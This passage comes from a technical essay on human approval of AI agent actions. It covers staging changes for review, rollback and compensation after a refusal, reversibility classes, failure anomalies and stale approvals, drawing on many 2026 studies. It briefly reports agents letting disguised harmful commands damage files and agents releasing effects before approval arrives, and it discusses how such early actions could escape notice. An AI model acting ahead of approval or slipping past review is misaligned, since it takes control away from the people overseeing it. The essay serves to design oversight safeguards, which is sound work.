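3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
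4. At the end, the user reviews all remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work.

Reading a secret is different because it can't be undone. YoloFS therefore prompts the user when a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, and the user can save the answer as a rule. If the user doesn't answer, YoloFS eventually denies access.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did harm, such as a code checker that deleted source files. On its own, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it considered the changes normal, but they stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. In one of these, a script copied a program to a new folder and deleted the original, and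 the agent assumed this was how the program was meant to be installed.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task and had a 99% success rate, while Claude Code alone averaged 0.9 interruptions and had a 98% success rate. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, averaged 0.4 interruptions, the same as YoloFS. These counts include only questions that stop the agent from continuing, so they leave out the final review, where the user of a staging system does much of the work. A program answered the prompts, and nobody tested whether people would have caught the three harmful changes that the agent accepted.

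### What the reviewer gains

A manager who is asked only to sign a contract for 18,000 euros has to imagine the rest of the plan. With the staged version, the manager can read the invitation, see that the whole meeting costs 21,400 euros and leaves 100 euros unspent, and notice that the speaker's talk is too long for the programme. The manager can also approve all four actions at once.

This may lead to more careful decisions. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues, without offering data, that people who have to approve every irreversible call end up approving everything. Anthropic's users rejected whole plans far more often than single actions, but plans and actions also differ in other ways, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

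These benefits depend on releasing exactly what the manager saw, so the agent must not improve the invitation after sending it for review. Atomix prevents this by sealing the transaction. Cordon writes a list of the staged changes before it commits and applies them only if they still match the list. Metere proposes checking afterwards that every effect in the outside world corresponds to one approved and executed action in the log, and that every such action corresponds to one effect. If the manager approved forty guests, an invitation to a forty-first would fail that check.

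### Facts that only action reveals

One objection to staging is that an agent learns much of what it needs by acting. It can't know how many guests will come until it has invited them, and a booking may produce a reference number that the next step requires. If its email is still in a queue, it won't find out that the address is wrong. The longer it works without real replies, the more of its plan depends on guesses.

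If a detail is missing, such as the coach company's reference number in the invitation, the agent can leave a placeholder for the software to fill in on release. It can also look for a harmless way to get the information. It could ask the speaker for her free dates, for example, and learn most of what it would from trying to book her. On its own files, the agent can act and look at the result, which is how Claude Code, with YoloFS, discovered the deleted source files.

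Staging works best up to the first decision that depends on how people respond. The agent can't sensibly choose between one coach and two before it knows how many guests want a ride, so it has to ask for approval of the invitations and the venue first, then prepare the transport once the replies are in.

### The cost to other customers

Holds are free for the company, but they reduce the venue's availability. If each hold lasts 48 hours and only one in four leads to a booking, the venue loses six days of availability to failed holds for every booking it gets. A person who plans one meeting a year does little harm, but an agent can place holds at ten venues in a minute. Venues could respond with shorter holds or deposits, and then staging would no longer be free.

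An agent can limit the damage by holding only what is scarce, at one supplier, and releasing the hold as soon as the manager refuses instead of letting it lapse. The escrow method also ties up only the amount needed. O'Neil compares it with a company that moves the money for a single deal into a special account and goes on using the rest. Suppliers don't have to offer holds, so a coach company that does presumably expects to gain more customers than it turns away.

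### Bundles too large to read

The most serious objection to staging is that the complete result can be too large to review. One YoloFS performance test ended with a commit of more than 100,000 files. A user will probably accept a list that long without reading it, so staging would replace many careless approvals with one careless approval of everything.

Software can shorten the list without hiding anything important. It can show the manager one invitation text and a list of 40 names instead of 40 invitations. It can also put payments and other irreversible actions first and collapse routine changes under a summary. Automatic checks can reject some bundles before a person sees them, as Cordon did when a cleanup command would have deleted more files than the rules allowed.

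The agent can also split the request into parts that the manager can approve or refuse separately, as long as each part makes sense without the others. The speaker could be one part, and the venue, coaches and invitations another. Splitting the second part further would let the manager approve coaches to a venue that the company hasn't booked.

Harmful changes that look legitimate are harder to catch. The deleted program folder would have appeared in the user's list, but so would many legitimate deletions. Before running each command, an agent could list the files it expects to change, and the software could highlight any other changes for the reviewer. That would have flagged the deleted folder only if the agent hadn't expected to delete it.

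## What can be undone after a refusal

Suppose the finance manager allowed the agent to risk the 180-euro cancellation fee, so it booked the coaches on Monday. It also drafted the programme and stored the invitations in the outbox. On Thursday the manager refuses the venue contract, and the agent must decide what to do about each of these steps. Designers of workflow systems, which route a company's tasks between people and programs, faced similar decisions long before AI agents existed.

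### Three decisions

*Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) covers how workflow systems respond to an exception, an event that takes a process off its normal course. It divides the response into three decisions: what happens to the interrupted step, what happens to the other steps, and what the system does to repair the effects.

They list 15 options for the interrupted step, depending on whether the system has offered it to someone, someone has accepted it, or work on it has begun. These are variations on six actions. The system can leave the step alone, restart it, give it to another person, offer it to a group again, mark it as failed, or mark it as completed. A failed step triggers nothing, while a completed one triggers the steps after it. If the staff-meeting software marked the contract as completed because the manager had answered, it would release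 the invitations even though the answer was no. Giving the step to another person makes sense if the manager is ill, but doing so after a refusal would let the agent ask one manager after another until somebody agreed.

The system can let the other steps continue, remove some or all of them from this run, or remove them from every run of the same process. If a manager refuses one venue, that affects only part of one plan, but a ban on all outside meetings affects every meeting the agent is arranging. The system can also leave the effects as they are, roll them back or compensate for them. The three decisions give 15 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations, although some don't suit every kind of exception.

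The staff meeting needs several of these at once:

| Step | State on Thursday | What the agent does | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue contract | Refused | Marks it as failed | None |
| Hold on the venue | Active until Friday | Releases it | Compensation, free |
| Programme | Drafted | Keeps it | None |
| Invitations | Written but not sent | Deletes them and keeps the guest list | Rollback |
| Coaches | Booked | Cancels them | Compensation, 180 euros |
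| Another venue | Not in the plan | Proposes it to the manager | A new step |

Russell and colleagues therefore let developers combine actions into longer responses and attach conditions to them. In their example, an order system skips a failed credit check if the credit is below 100 dollars and repeats the check if it is higher. If the customer's account is frozen, the system stops and rolls back the whole order. Developers can write such responses only for exceptions they expect. A refusal is easy to expect, but an agent's steps are harder to predict, so a developer may have to attach the response to a tool, such as the one that books coaches, rather than to a step in a particular plan.

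### Alternatives chosen in advance

Proposing another venue is easier if the agent already knows which one. Database researchers developed flexible transactions around 1990 for tasks that span several independent databases. The developer lists several paths to the same goal in advance, in order of preference. If a path fails, the system compensates for the steps that the next path can't use and continues from there. Russell and colleagues note that the Exotica research project brought both sagas and flexible transactions to FlowMark, a commercial workflow product.

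For the staff meeting, the preferred path might be the 18,000-euro venue with a 2,500-euro speaker, followed by the 19,500-euro venue with a cheaper speaker, and finally the company's own canteen, without coaches. The agent can safely work on what all three share, such as the guest list and a programme that doesn't mention any rooms. Only the first two paths need coaches, and a coach booking to the first venue's address fits only the first path.

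The fee also leaves less money for a speaker. With the second venue, the company would have had 1,100 euros left, but after cancelling and rebooking the coaches it has 920 (21,500 − 19,500 − 900 − 180). If the coach company agrees to change the address instead, the 180 euros may stay in the budget.

Before taking an irreversible step, the agent should know that at least one path from there can be finished.

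Listing the alternatives doesn't authorise them. The manager may have refused the first venue because the company has no money for outside meetings, which would rule out the second venue too. The agent can show the manager all three paths in its original request and ask which are acceptable. If the manager replies "not this venue, but you may book the other one", the agent can continue without waiting for a second approval.

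### Approval with changes

Sometimes the manager approves something different from what the agent requested. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets an approver narrow an action, so the agent gets permission for less than it requested.

A narrower permission can disrupt the plan. Suppose the manager approves only the venue's smaller room, which costs 16,000 euros and seats 35. The address and date are the same, so the coach booking is still valid. But the agent has written 40 invitations, and someone has to decide which five people to leave out.

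The software can treat the edit as a refusal of the old contract and an approval of a new one. It then looks for finished steps that used a value the manager changed. In this case, those steps are the guest list, the invitations and any part of the programme that needs the larger room. After a plain refusal, the agent can assume it must undo everything specific to the venue, but after an edit it has to work out what still fits.

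The venue also has to accept the change. It offered the larger room on certain terms and may not have the smaller one free. Until the venue agrees, the agent has the manager's consent but no contract, so it should hold the invitations. If the venue refuses, the agent has to go back to the manager, because the original request is no longer approved.

### When restoring the past does damage

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes according to how well someone could reverse them.

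| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Read a calendar |
| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Edit a private draft |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Book coaches that cost 180 euros to cancel |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who may open the guest list |
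| Irreversible | Nobody can take the effect back or make up for it | Email confidential prices to an outsider |

An action counts as restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent is allowed to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of every edit may meet only the first condition.

Restoring a perfect copy of a file's earlier state can still erase work that someone else has done on it since. Waghmare and Sufi tested a file in which an agent edited one paragraph and another person later edited a different one. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test, while merging the changes removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both had changed the same line, the merging program left the file as it was, so a person would have had to decide which change to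 keep.

They found the same problem in Git, where a common command undoes the latest commit (a saved set of changes). When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compared the two states would have counted this as a success.

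These were small tests on artificial files, but the longer an approval takes, the more likely such later changes become. After three days, colleagues may have added lunch times and a fire-safety talk to the draft programme. To undo its own part, the agent has to remove only what it added, and if its changes overlap with theirs, it has to ask a person.

### Eight ways an undo can go wrong

Most of the staff meeting's effects are outside the company's files. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, model what can happen to such effects. They start with an agent that has 1,500 euros for a trip and, to save time, books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but they total 1,600 euros. The agent gives up the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller still pays for it even though every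 call worked.

Their model keeps separate records of what actually happened in the world and the status the agent's software has recorded for it, which may be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". An effect survives if it happened and no later action neutralised it. The model compares the surviving effects with the way the task ended. If the agent gave up the trip, no booking should survive, and if it completed the trip, every necessary booking should.

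Trofimov and Novikov derive eight anomalies from this comparison:

| Anomaly | What happens | Staff-meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent repeats an action that had already worked | It books the coaches twice |
| Missing effect | The agent finishes the task although a required effect never happened | It invites guests without a confirmed venue |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent compensates without knowing whether there is anything to undo | It claims a refund for a booking that never went through |
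| Residue | An effect survives after the agent gives up the task | The company has to pay the speaker after the meeting is off |
| Premature release | An effect that may have to go leaves the agent's control too early | Guests receive invitations before the manager answers |
| Contaminated speculation | A step that stays relied on one that goes | The programme names a room at the refused venue |
| Conflicting release | Two separate runs change the same thing, and the order matters | Two agents send the staff different dates |
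| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an effect, but an outsider has already reacted to it | A guest has bought a train ticket |

The list follows from three questions. The first is what the agent does when it doesn't know whether an action worked. It can repeat the action, assume it worked or compensate for it, which gives the first three anomalies. The second is how an effect relates to the end of the task, and the next three anomalies concern whether the effect survives, when it happens and what depends on it. The third is who outside the run is involved, either another agent or an observer, which gives the last two. Trofimov and Novikov believe that these cover every such failure their model can represent, but they haven't proved it. They deliberately leave out planning errors, such as booking a venue in the wrong city, and security breaches.

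Residue, premature release, contaminated speculation and phantom compensation are especially likely to come to light after a refusal, because all four involve effects that happened before the task's outcome was known.

### Costs that survive the cancellation

An action's effects can remain after a refusal because no compensating action exists, because the agent never ran it, or because it repaired only part of the damage. For example, the speaker's fee can't be refunded once her 24-hour refund period is over.

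The coach booking is harder to classify. Cancelling it frees the vehicles for other customers but costs the company 180 euros. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, the booking is compensable only if the person responsible accepts that cost, which the manager did on Monday. If nobody had, cancelling would leave the company with a loss it had never agreed to risk.

An agent can avoid leftover commitments after a refusal by checking prices or placing holds before it books anything. The agent planning the trip could have asked for both prices before booking, added them up and stopped with nothing to undo. This works only if the tools can quote a price or make a provisional reservation without completing the booking.

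### Effects released too early

Trofimov and Novikov illustrate premature release with an agent that sends a job offer while the company is still deciding whether to approve the hire. If the company says no, the agent can withdraw the offer, but the candidate has already read it.

Whether the agent was wrong to send the offer early depends on the company's policy. Under what Trofimov and Novikov call a compensation-safe policy, an agent may act early if it can compensate later. A stricter, speculation-safe policy forbids it to release any effect that might have to be undone. The agent breaks this stricter policy as soon as it sends the offer, even if the company later approves the hire.

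A company that checks only outcomes could take a long time to notice that an agent acts before getting approval. If reviewers approve 97% of requests, only about 1 in 33 of the agent's early actions will look wrong. To catch the problem, the company has to compare the time of each external effect with the time of the approval it needed.

The strict policy isn't always possible. An agent negotiating a price can't find out how the other side will react without making an offer. It can make the offer explicitly conditional on approval. The other side still learns the offer but has less reason to rely on it.

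### Kept steps that relied on withdrawn ones

Even a draft programme can cause problems if the agent keeps it after the venue is refused. It may include a session on the roof terrace or leave ten minutes for the walk from the car park, and those details will be wrong when the company chooses another venue.

In Trofimov and Novikov's version, one branch of a task reserves a room and another sends invitations that name it. The agent then cancels the reservation but keeps the result of the second branch. In their notation, an arrow from *e*₁ to *e*₂ in dep(*e*₂ ← *e*₁) means that the agent produced *e*₂ after observing *e*₁. The combination to avoid is:

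dep(*e*₂ ← *e*₁), where *e*₂ is final and *e*₁ does not survive

The problem arises because *e*₂ relied on *e*₁, whether or not either can be reversed. Even if the agent could delete the invitations, they would mislead the guests for as long as they named the wrong room.

*Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing workflows that AI systems generate, rejects any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on one that is no longer valid. In the staff meeting example, the agent could not cancel the venue until it had withdrawn the programme or replaced the parts that relied on the venue. *Mnemosyne* also never deletes the old records, so a person can later see what the agent cancelled and why.

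The rule works only if the software has recorded what each step relied on. If the model read the venue's brochure and wrote the programme from memory an hour later, the software may not have recorded the link. When records are missing, the agent can search everything it plans to keep for the refused venue's name, address, prices and times. This would find the roof terrace if the text named it, but it might miss the ten-minute walk.

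### Reactions outside the agent's reach

A phantom compensation looks complete to the agent. The agent may have sent a correction to every guest, but the company's systems have no record of the train ticket one guest has already bought, and no tool to cancel it.

Releasing a hold can be just as incomplete, because the venue may have turned away another customer who has since booked elsewhere.

The company can still pay for the train ticket once someone tells it about the ticket. In the correction, the agent can ask whether anyone has spent money because of the invitation and say whom to contact. That won't help with every reaction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that nobody can undo physical harm done by an agent that controls a robot, so it may be better to prevent such actions or compensate the victim.

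Trofimov and Novikov checked their list of anomalies against six recent systems for running agents, including Atomix, Cordon and Robust Agent Compensation. None of the six systems controls how outsiders react. Staging the invitations prevents the problem because the guests never see them, but the agent has to stage them before the refusal.

### Four limits that agent software can't remove

Some of these anomalies would remain no matter how well a company designed its agent. Trofimov and Novikov identify four points at which the agent's software needs help from the tool or from someone who controls access to it. They argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later.

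**Unknown outcomes.** Suppose the agent orders the coaches on Monday and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the order was lost or the coach company accepted it and the reply was lost. After the refusal, cancelling could produce a refund for a booking that doesn't exist, while doing nothing could leave the agent's company with coaches to pay for. Waiting won't reveal which happened. The coach company has to provide a way to find out, such as an order status page or support for idempotency keys.

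Two actions commute if their order doesn't change the result. Two deposits into an account commute, but two emails that give different dates for the same meeting don't, because people tend to believe the later one. If both actions are reversible, the software can undo them and repeat them in the right order. It can't unsend emails, so something has to make the agents take turns before either sends anything.

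**Outside reactions.** A compensating action acts only on the original effect, not on what other people did in response, such as a guest buying a train ticket after receiving an invitation. The only general protection is to control who can see the original effect before it is final.

**Several irreversible actions at once.** Suppose the manager approves a plan that requires the agent to sign non-cancellable contracts with the venue and a caterer. If the software crashes after the first signature, or the caterer withdraws, the agent may be unable to either complete the plan or cancel the first contract. To avoid this, both companies would have to promise beforehand that they could complete their part, as in the two-phase commit used by databases. The same problem can arise if two managers have to approve the two contracts and the second refuses after the agent has signed the first. The agent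 should therefore collect every approval before it signs anything.

### What tools reveal about undoing

An agent that uses another company's tool can plan for a refusal only if it knows whether the tool supports cancellations, holds or status checks. Trofimov and Novikov examined how much of this information tools provide through the Model Context Protocol.

Under the protocol, a tool can carry four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. On 27 July 2026, the researchers copied the protocol's official registry, which listed 18,688 different servers. They tried to get a list of tools from each of the 9,234 servers available over the internet, without running any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

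About 74% of the tools had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four, but these figures depend heavily on one publisher, which supplied 44,227 of the tools (45%) and filled in all four hints for every one. Without that publisher, only 30.3% of the tools had all four, and 47.2% had none.

The hint about destructive changes is the closest thing to a risk label. It was present on 65.8% of the tools, but it applies only to tools that can change data. Of all tools, 12.9% had a risk label that applied, and 3.1% were labeled as able to make destructive changes. These two figures change little when the large publisher is left out.

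None of the four hints can indicate how to cancel an action, how long cancellation is free, whether the tool offers holds or how to check if a call succeeded. The written description of a tool that books coaches can include all this, but descriptions will differ between tools, so the agent has to interpret each one and the developer can't write one rule for every tool. Many tools may also be safer than their hints suggest, because the census recorded only the hints and didn't test how the tools behave.

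Waghmare and Sufi assigned reversibility classes to 536 tools on 20 servers and compared them with the classes derived from the tools' hints. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 had a different class when it was derived from the hints. By the researchers' classes, software that followed the hints would have skipped a required approval for 20 tools and asked for an unnecessary one for 41. No combination of hints could produce the "compensable" class, which an agent would need for the coaches.

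Their own classes are only drafts, however. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI system, the new rating matched the old one in 75 cases. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A tool that edits a document is restorable if the document is private but not if customers are reading it, so a label on the tool isn't enough to show whether an edit can be undone.

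Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 of the 536 tools (21%) as irreversible, while Anthropic judged only 0.8% of its tool calls irreversible. The figures differ partly because the first is a share of available tools and the second is a share of the calls agents made. The labels also help explain the gap, since Waghmare and Sufi treat any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it later.

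### How many agent systems offer rollback

Rollback is rare in research on agents that keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on such agents and their foundations. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27, or about 6%, offered any kind of rollback. The share offering rollback was zero before 2025 and reached 9.5% for works from 2026.

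Even the 27 include three different abilities: restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. The last matters most for the coaches, and Ding and colleagues say it is rarer than the total suggests. The exact number is uncertain, since two people who coded the same sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The sample also consists of research papers, so it doesn't show what share of commercial agents can undo their work.

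Older workflow products had similar gaps. Russell and colleagues compared eight products and process languages in 2006 and found that only one supported rollback as a response to any of the exceptions they studied, although most supported compensation.

Recent rollback systems for agents mainly restore the information an agent has and the environment it works in, such as its files or browser. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. That memory is useful after a refusal because, without it, an agent returned to Monday morning would have the same plan as before and might ask the manager to approve the same venue again.

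*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. The study used a language model to analyse 95 runs in which teams of agents failed at a task. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of the tasks involved answering questions rather than booking things, so the numbers may differ for an agent like the one planning the staff meeting.

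The software should also keep its log of external effects separate from the state it rolls back, or the agent may book the coaches a second time. An idempotency key may not prevent this, because the model may word the order differently when it writes it again, which would change a key calculated from the wording.

Rollback could become easier if companies offered it as a shared service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests standard procedures for undoing agents' actions, which would also help people harmed by a hijacked agent. But staff or software would have to check every rollback request, and users who expected mistakes to be reversible might supervise their agents less carefully.

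### When a compensation fails

A cancellation is an action in the outside world, so it can fail like any other. The coach company's website may be down, the free cancellation period may have ended, or the reply may get lost. If each cancellation works 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that has to make five will complete them all only about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

A reasonable procedure for the agent is:

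1. Check the current state of the booking before trying again. The first cancellation may have worked even though no confirmation arrived.
2. If the booking still exists and the error looks temporary, repeat the cancellation with the same idempotency key. Stop when the cancellation terms change, because a request that was free on Monday may be expensive on Tuesday.
3. Carry on with cancellations that don't depend on the one that failed. A problem with the coaches is no reason to keep the venue waiting.
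4. Look for another acceptable result. The coach company may agree to change the address or date even if it won't cancel.
5. If nothing works, give the case to a person, with the booking reference, the cost, the next deadline and a list of what the agent has tried.

The agent should keep the task open until someone has dealt with what remains. If it reports only that the manager refused and the meeting is off, nobody will know that two coaches are still coming. When an action can't be undone, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the user so and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up message after an email.

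Compensations may need approval too. Mnemosyne sends every recovery action through the same checks as any other action, which stops an agent from passing off a forbidden action as "cleaning up". But if the agent must ask the manager before cancelling the speaker, the speaker's 24-hour refund period could end before the manager answers. The agent can avoid this second wait by asking for permission to book and to cancel in the same request, with a limit on the cancellation cost.

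A delayed order can also arrive after its own cancellation. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes a charge that goes through after its refund. The agent might likewise order the coaches, receive no reply, and send a cancellation after the refusal. The coach company finds no booking and ignores the cancellation. An hour later, its system processes the delayed order and books the coaches. If the cancellation includes the order's identifier, the coach company can store that identifier and reject the order when it arrives. If the coach company doesn't support this, the agent has to check again later for a booking.

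To find such faults before a real refusal occurs, arc42 recommends making each step fail on purpose and delivering a cancellation before the order it cancels. It also suggests an alert when the oldest unfinished task passes a certain age, and regular comparisons of the services' records. For the staff meeting, that would mean comparing the agent's log with the coach company's list of bookings and asking a person about any booking that appears in only one of them.

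## Whether an approval still holds when it arrives

Suppose the staff-meeting agent places the hold on the venue and asks the finance manager for a signature at nine on Monday morning. The manager approves the contract at eleven on Wednesday, 50 hours later. The hold lapsed two hours earlier, and the venue no longer offers that contract. The room is still free, but it now costs 18,600 euros instead of 18,000. With the coaches and the speaker, the meeting would cost 22,000 euros, 500 over budget.

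### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks that it may do something, the situation changes, and the program acts on the outdated result. Inside one computer, the gap between check and action usually lasts milliseconds, so a change happens in it only by bad luck or because an attacker timed it. A person's review can stretch the gap to days, during which prices, stock levels and permissions routinely change.

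Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives a minimal example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to transfer 1 credit, and the request goes to a person for review. Meanwhile, a second agent transfers 1 credit from a different account, which brings the team to its limit. If the person then approves the first transfer and the software makes it, the team will have spent 11. Each transfer was within the limit when the software checked it. The transfers involve different accounts, so a system that only checked for two changes to the same account would find no conflict. Peng calls the outdated permission a stale approval.

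### Changes the agent makes itself

An agent that keeps working during the review can invalidate the approval it is waiting for. Suppose it learns on Tuesday that five more people are coming and replaces the draft contract with one for 45 places. On Wednesday the manager, who read Monday's draft, approves "the venue contract", and the agent signs a version that nobody has reviewed. The agent could also leave the contract unchanged but hire the speaker, spending the money the manager was counting on.

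The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues prevents the first mistake by storing each approval with a hash of the approved item. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The component that performs the action recomputes the hash and refuses to act if the two hashes differ. If the reviewer edits the item, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the component accepts only the result. The hash check doesn't help with the speaker, because spending the money doesn't change the contract's text.

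### Checking at the end instead of locking

Database researchers worked on a version of this problem with a shorter timescale in the early 1980s. In *Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson divide a transaction into phases. In the read phase, the transaction reads data without locking it and makes its changes in a private copy. In the validation phase, the database checks whether other transactions have meanwhile changed what it read. If they have, the transaction starts again. Otherwise, the write phase makes its changes public.

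The method is called "optimistic" because it assumes that conflicts are rare, an assumption that is less likely to hold for long tasks. *Concurrency Control in Database Systems* (2018), a summary of a 1981 paper on combining the method with locks, explains that a long transaction fails validation more often because more transactions commit while it runs. For example, if a record changes at random once a day on average, the chance of a change is about 0.002% within two seconds but about 88% within 50 hours (1 − e^(−50/24)). Starting again also takes much more work when the finance manager has to do another review.

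Wächter and Reuter at the University of Stuttgart designed the ConTract model for such long tasks. Rahm and Müller's *Das ConTract-Modell* lists flexible locking through "isolation predicates" among the model's aims. A predicate here is a condition that must be true for a later step. The system can protect just that condition during the wait, or check it again when the task resumes, without locking the whole record.

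For the venue contract, the condition might be that the room is free on the date and costs at most 18,100 euros, which is what the budget leaves after the coaches and the speaker. The agent could still sign if the price fell or the venue changed its phone number, but not if the price were 18,600 euros.

### An old approval overwrites newer work

In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) produced a stale approval in a working agent system. One session read a protected file and asked for permission to change it. While that request was pending, a second session got permission to change the same file and saved its edit. The first session's approval then came through. The software checked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permission rules had changed. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so the older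 edit replaced the newer one.

Only one of the eight live runs released an outdated approval, and the overwrite happened in that run. This proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

The researchers then ran 300 scripted cases through the original software and through a version that also compared the file's current revision number with its number at approval. In 160 cases, the file had changed since the approval. The original software overwrote newer work in all of them, while the revised version blocked every overwrite. In the other 140 cases, the approval was still current or someone had approved the change again, and both versions made the change.

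Zhang and colleagues also explain why a time limit can't replace this check. A short limit rejects the answers of people who read carefully, while a long one still lets through a conflict that arose a few seconds after the request.

### Approvals for one state and one use

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties an approval to the person or system that gave it, the state of the task and the version of the plan, and allows it to be used only once. If a company approves the payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer counts, even though the payment request hasn't changed.

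*EffectMatch* marks the approval as used just before acting, and only one process can mark it. If the software crashes immediately afterwards, the approval stays used. Someone may have to review the payment again, but the crash can't lead to a second payment.

The researchers tested the checks by removing them one at a time:

| Attempt | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same approval twice | Refused in 20 of 20 runs | 20 duplicate effects |
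| Use an approval that belongs to another run | Refused in 45 of 45 | 45 accepted |
| Swap the result after the software has checked it | Refused in 20 of 20 | 20 wrong results saved |

The swap test replaced an invoice marked "paid" with a version marked "cancelled" after the software had checked it. The researchers built each case to trigger one particular check, so the results show that each check is necessary but don't measure how often agents make these mistakes.

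### When a change doesn't matter

A check that refuses an action after any change also refuses many actions that are still fine. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from actions that should be refused, using the example of an agent that wants to refund 80 pounds for a defective product. When the agent made the request, it was allowed to refund up to 100 pounds.

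| Change during the wait | Right response |
|---|---|
| The refund limit falls to 90 pounds | Go ahead |
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and go ahead |
| Someone corrects the record, and the product was not defective | Make a new plan |
| The refund limit falls to 50 pounds | Block the refund |
| Another worker has already refunded the customer | Block the refund |

All five changes give a record a new version number, which Lyu and colleagues call a version conflict. Only the last three are decision conflicts, in which a reason for the refund no longer holds. Their system, ATR, records the reasons as conditions that software can test, and retests those that a change might affect. It responded correctly in all 210,000 runs of 15 scripted cases. A method that replanned after every version change did so unnecessarily in all 84,000 runs where the action was still justified.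 Developers had written the conditions and the correct responses by hand, so the test doesn't show whether they could list every condition for a real task.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when the list is incomplete. Their benchmark, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. For each operation, it changes the data just before the action, sometimes in a way that makes the action unsafe and sometimes harmlessly. They compared three checks in a real database:

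| The check refuses the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe actions allowed, listed conditions | Unlisted hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| A listed condition is no longer true | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

The condition check caught every danger someone had listed and none of the others. For example, it missed an approval that expired after the agent read it, which the other two checks caught because the expiry changed the record. All three missed a file that gained a new user just before the agent deleted it, because the database kept that information in another table. The researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so 80% isn't an estimate of how often a version check would get in the way at a real company.

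These results suggest using version numbers to notice changes and conditions to judge them. If something the agent relied on has changed and no condition covers it, the agent should treat the approval as doubtful and ask.

Conditions also can't fully reproduce a person's judgement. Suppose another venue drops its price to 15,000 euros on Tuesday. The original room is still free at 18,000, so every condition for signing holds, but the manager might now prefer the cheaper venue. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes two standards that give different answers here. Under the strict standard, everything the decision relied on must be unchanged, including the other venue's price if the manager compared the two. Under the weaker standard, the action only has to be acceptable now. A company could reasonably accept the weaker standard for a hotel room and insist on the strict one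 for a building lease.

### Four remedies

An agent can deal with the risk of a stale approval in four ways:

| Remedy | In the staff meeting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve what the approval rests on | The venue keeps the room and the price until the manager answers | The venue has to agree, and other customers lose the room |
| Recheck stated conditions | Sign if the room is free and costs at most 18,100 euros | Misses anything nobody listed |
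| Recheck everything | Sign only if nothing the manager saw has changed | Refuses after harmless changes |
| Ask again | Send the manager the new price | Takes another review, during which the terms may change again |

Peng's experiments show that a reservation can save an approved action that would fail with only a recheck. In one, a transfer waited one second for a simulated approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget tried to go ahead. With a recheck, the 16 unrelated transfers succeeded, but so did the competitor, and the approved transfer failed because the money was gone. With a reservation, the 16 also succeeded, the software rejected the competitor immediately, and the approved transfer went through. Locking the whole system also protected the approved transfer, but it made the 16 unrelated transfers wait.

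In a larger test with up to 64 teams, every pending approval became useless with a recheck and none did with a reservation. The failure rate was so high because many teams in the test were competing for the same money. A recheck still prevents overspending, but the manager's work is wasted when the recheck fails. However, reservations let fewer unrelated transfers finish within the one-second wait. With 64 teams, 12.4% finished in that time, compared with 18.0% for Peng's own version of the recheck.

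As with the escrow method, these reservations protect a budget only if all spending goes through the same software. Even a hold on a venue may cover less than the agent assumes. If the venue guarantees the room but not the price, the agent can extend the hold past Wednesday and still be charged 18,600 euros.

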